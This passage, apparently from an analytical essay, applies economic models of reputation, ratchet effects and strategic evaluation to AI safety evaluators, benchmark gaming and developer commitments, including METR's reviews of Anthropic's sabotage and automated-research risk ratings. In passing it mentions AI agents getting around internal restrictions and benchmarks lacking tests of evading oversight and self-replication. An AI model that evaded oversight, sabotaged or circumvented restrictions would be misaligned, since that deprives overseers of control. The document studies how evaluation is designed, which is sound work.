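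The ratio of ten is an assumption, and there have been too few AI disasters to estimate the real one. The developer will also usually hear about a near miss first and may want to hide it, especially if a court could award large damages. Charnock and colleagues list several options for evaluators working inside a company, including unannounced assessments and assessments that begin after particular events. They favour continuous assessment partly because it lets evaluators check whether earlier fixes still work. Each of these arrangements could raise the chance of detection well above 1% before any disaster occurs.

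### When reputation is too weak

Credit rating agencies have long argued that they have to be strict because investors would otherwise stop trusting them. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested this argument with a formal model after the agencies had given overly generous ratings to complex mortgage products. They found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products.

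The honesty condition shows why. Suppose an agency earns $10 million a year from ordinary ratings, its d is 0.9 and it has a 20% chance of being caught. Its expected loss from giving a false rating is 0.2 × $10 million × 9 = $18 million, so it would refuse $15 million to give one but accept $30 million. An AI evaluator that earned most of its income from a few very valuable models could face the same temptation. Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" model, in which a central body stands between the agency and the company it rates, much like the common fund for AI evaluators.

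The value of a reputation also changes over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, expect ratings to be less accurate in a boom, when fees are high, good analysts can easily find other jobs, and few of the rated securities default. An AI boom could have similar effects, because developers and evaluators hire from the same small group of specialists and a long run without disasters makes careless work hard to spot.

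Cole and Cooley reach a more optimistic result in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation leads agencies to issue sound ratings, and the remaining distortion comes from companies, which can buy a rating and then keep it secret. The two models make different assumptions about agencies' income and what investors can learn, so neither is enough to predict what will happen in AI. But the optimistic result depends on investors discovering bad ratings reasonably often, and a 1% chance per release seems too low for that.

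An evaluator can also save money by guessing. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) model commentators who can investigate an AI developer or make an uninformed recommendation. A correct recommendation improves their reputation and a wrong one damages it. Investigating is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the difference in reputation between a correct and a wrong recommendation, exceeds the cost of the investigation.

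In the worked case, an evaluator that called every model safe without testing would be wrong 20% of the time. If people always found out about these errors, a $1 million investigation would be worthwhile when at least $5 million of reputation was at stake. If they found out only after an incident, at least $100 million would have to be at stake. Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the game, but for only one round, so that part of the study can't show how reputations build up.

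### When reputation makes honest people lie

Caring about the future can make an honest adviser less truthful. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. If the decision-maker suspects the adviser of favouring one choice, the adviser may avoid recommending that choice even when it is right. If the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information.

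Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that an evaluator is an alarmist who calls every model dangerous. An honest evaluator would call 20% of models dangerous. By Bayes' rule, one warning raises the chance that the evaluator is an alarmist to 68%, while a report that the model is safe reduces it to zero. An honest evaluator that has found a real danger may therefore withhold its warning so that the regulator will listen to it next time.

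An honest evaluator would not get full credit for its warning even if an incident followed, because an alarmist would have given the same warning. The regulator would return to its original estimate of 30%. An evaluator with close ties to a developer could have the opposite problem and exaggerate a danger to prove its independence.

*Bad Reputation* (Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, 2003) shows how such fears can destroy a market, using the example of a mechanic who knows whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine. Dishonest mechanics always recommend a new engine, so an honest one, to protect future business, avoids recommending it even when the car needs it. Motorists realise that even an honest mechanic's advice is unreliable, and they stop coming. The problem gets worse the more the mechanic cares about future business.

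Ely and Välimäki also found that the losses can be avoided if the customer has long-term interests too. A regulator that expects to use an evaluator for years can listen to several warnings and judge them together. It should also check the evidence behind a warning, because an evaluator doesn't have to prove its honesty by saying what people want to hear if others can repeat its work.

### Hiding good results from a regulator

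Developers can also have a reason to hide good news. Economists call this the ratchet effect, which Martin Weitzman (1980) analysed in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. If a factory beats its target, its managers may face a higher target next year, so they hold back.

Suppose the developer discovers a way to make its models safer for an extra $20 million per release, and the regulator would reward it with a $50 million fee reduction. The developer gains $30 million on the first release. But if the regulator then makes the new method compulsory and ends the reward, the developer loses $20 million on every later release. If d is 0.9, those losses are worth $180 million, so the developer does better to keep the discovery secret.

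The regulator could promise to keep the old standard and the reward for five releases. The developer would then gain about $123 million over those releases and lose about $118 million afterwards, so disclosure would be slightly profitable. But the regulator could not tighten the standard during those five releases, even if the models became much more dangerous.

### Why tests wear out

A developer also learns about the tests. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study how this affects what developers train their models to do. In their setup, society cares about many tasks, but the evaluator and the developer each know only some of them. The evaluator announces how it will choose its test tasks and calculate a score. The developer then trains a model to score as high as possible.

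If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else. Working only on those tasks isn't cheating, since the developer may never have seen the exact questions and the model's gains on them may be real. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed public test can guarantee the best result for society whenever the evaluator is unaware of some tasks.

Random private tests can work better than published ones because the developer doesn't know what the evaluator is unable to test. For example, an evaluator might be able to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not whether it deceives users. If the evaluator published both tests, the developer could ignore deception. If it announced only that it would draw one task at random from a private collection, the developer would have a reason to fix deception too, provided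 it thought the collection might include it.

The benefit depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues show that when the evaluator scores a single random task, society's loss is at most 4B times the distance between the probabilities the developer assigns to each task appearing and the weights that reflect how much each task matters to society. B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. If the probabilities match the weights, the loss is zero. If the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator has no test for deception, the private test gives the developer no reason to work on deception.

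A score based on one task is also very noisy. Using k tasks reduces the variance of the score to roughly 1/k of what it was, but it reveals more about the evaluator's collection. If there are F tasks in all and the developer starts with beliefs that match society's priorities, the loss after t rounds is at most

4B kt / (kt + F)

The table uses an F of 400.

| Tasks shown per round | Limit after 1 round | Limit after 10 rounds | First round in which the limit exceeds B |
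|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01B | 0.10B | 134 |
| 4 | 0.04B | 0.36B | 34 |
| 32 | 0.30B | 1.78B | 5 |

The loss can never be more than B, because B is the largest possible difference on any task. The formula therefore becomes uninformative once kt passes F/3. A slightly tighter version of the proof replaces the 4 with a 2, which raises that threshold to F. Both versions give only an upper bound, so the actual loss could be much smaller.

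### A simulated developer and 400 tasks

Truong and colleagues tested the theory with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They used the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions to identify eight underlying skills. They simulated a developer dividing a limited training budget among those skills. The simulation included 400 tasks, but the evaluator knew only the 90 that depended on four of the skills.

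With a fixed public test, the developer neglected the other four skills no matter how many tasks the evaluator published. With random private tests, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. The improvement was smaller if the developer knew about fewer skills or had fewer sample tasks.

The researchers then repeated the game for 200 rounds. When the evaluator never updated its tasks, society's loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks per round. When the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps in its collection, the loss rose at first and then fell, because what the developer had learned went out of date.

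This remedy requires evaluators to discover what they have missed. Truong and colleagues suggest using reports of failures after release, audits of which skills the tests cover, and checks of whether models' rankings change with the choice of tasks. The total loss over 200 rounds varied by a factor of about 90 across the combinations they simulated. The worst results came from showing many tasks and updating slowly, and the paper notes that many real benchmarks work this way.

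The paper also includes a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but it was only a rough guide in the simulation. When the evaluator replaced 1% of its test mix each round, the formula gave about 10 tasks, but 3 worked best. At 10%, it gave about 12, but 34 worked best, although many nearby numbers did almost as well. The experiment used skills from real models but a simulated developer, so it is unclear how quickly a real company would learn to exploit a private test.

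In the worked case, the evaluator's test misses 10% of dangerous models, and a clean result no longer justifies a release without safeguards once the miss rate exceeds 32.4%. If the developer learned enough from each release to raise the miss rate by four percentage points, the rate would exceed that limit after six releases.

### What it costs to keep tests fresh

New tests are expensive, especially for the most capable models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that replacing worn-out questions takes scarce expert judgement, and that private companies spend too little on it because others get most of the benefit. Even when researchers write new tests, evaluators may be slow to adopt them. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a set of tests run from Stanford University, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds every year.

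Public tests have also had large gaps in the areas that matter most for safety. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) counted how many questions in a set of benchmarks covered the risks listed in the EU's rules. It found 31 questions on offensive cyber capabilities, and none on evading human oversight, self-replicating or automating AI research. Specialist evaluators now test some of these abilities, so the count mainly shows how little a developer could learn about safety by competing on ordinary leaderboards.

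Keeping the questions secret may not be enough. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that companies increasingly train models on tasks that look like benchmarks, and that some leading testing platforms also serve as training platforms. A model can therefore do well on a hidden test because it has practised very similar tasks.

Private tests can also make scores less useful. Dave and colleagues' simulated market had 13 benchmarks, each with its own weighting of skills such as coding and safety. Making the questions and weights private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which skills the private version rewarded. Three of the study's researchers also worked on *Strategic Evaluation*, so the two papers aren't fully independent support for private tests.

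Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator. *The Benchmark Ceiling* suggests publishing the procedure but not the current questions. An evaluator could also publish questions once it had replaced them, which would let people judge its past work without helping developers prepare for the next test.

### Did outside reviews change the stated risk?

Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how repeated scrutiny works. In 2026, METR reviewed three of the company's ratings, one for sabotage and two for automated research.

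| Risk | Anthropic's rating | METR's response |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Accepted the rating |
| Automated research, February report | Very low | Accepted the rating but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| Automated research, models of mid-July | Low | Accepted the rating but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

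METR accepted the rating each time, so none of these reviews gave Anthropic a direct reason to change it. The criticism was about the evidence and the thresholds. METR later objected that the August report understated the acceleration of research, but that objection wasn't about the stated risk either.

Anthropic raised one rating from "very low" to "low" in August. The company benefits from low ratings, so people can reasonably believe it thought the risk had gone up. Its models had also become more capable since February, which could explain the higher rating, so the change is only weak evidence that outside review had any influence.

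Future reports would be easier to compare if they included forecasts that people could check within months. For example, Anthropic and METR could each predict how many times AI agents would get around Anthropic's internal restrictions before the next report. After several reports, readers would know whose predictions were more accurate. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that developers publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, then report their progress. Readers could then see whether a review had changed anything besides the wording.

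Reputation should enforce a promise to pause more easily than an honest rating, because a company can't easily hide a broken promise. If a pause would cost the developer $200 million in business, its d is 0.9 and a broken promise is certain to be detected, the developer should keep its promise as long as people's trust is worth at least $22 million per release.

However, a company can rewrite a promise before it has to keep it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

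That position is understandable for a company that would lose customers by pausing alone, and changing the policy openly is better than breaking it secretly. But the change removes the promise when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to release an unsafe model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators working inside companies could eventually check whether the companies keep any future commitments on the pace of development. This would make broken promises easier to detect, but a company could still withdraw a promise before breaking it, unless the terms required long notice or someone else's consent.
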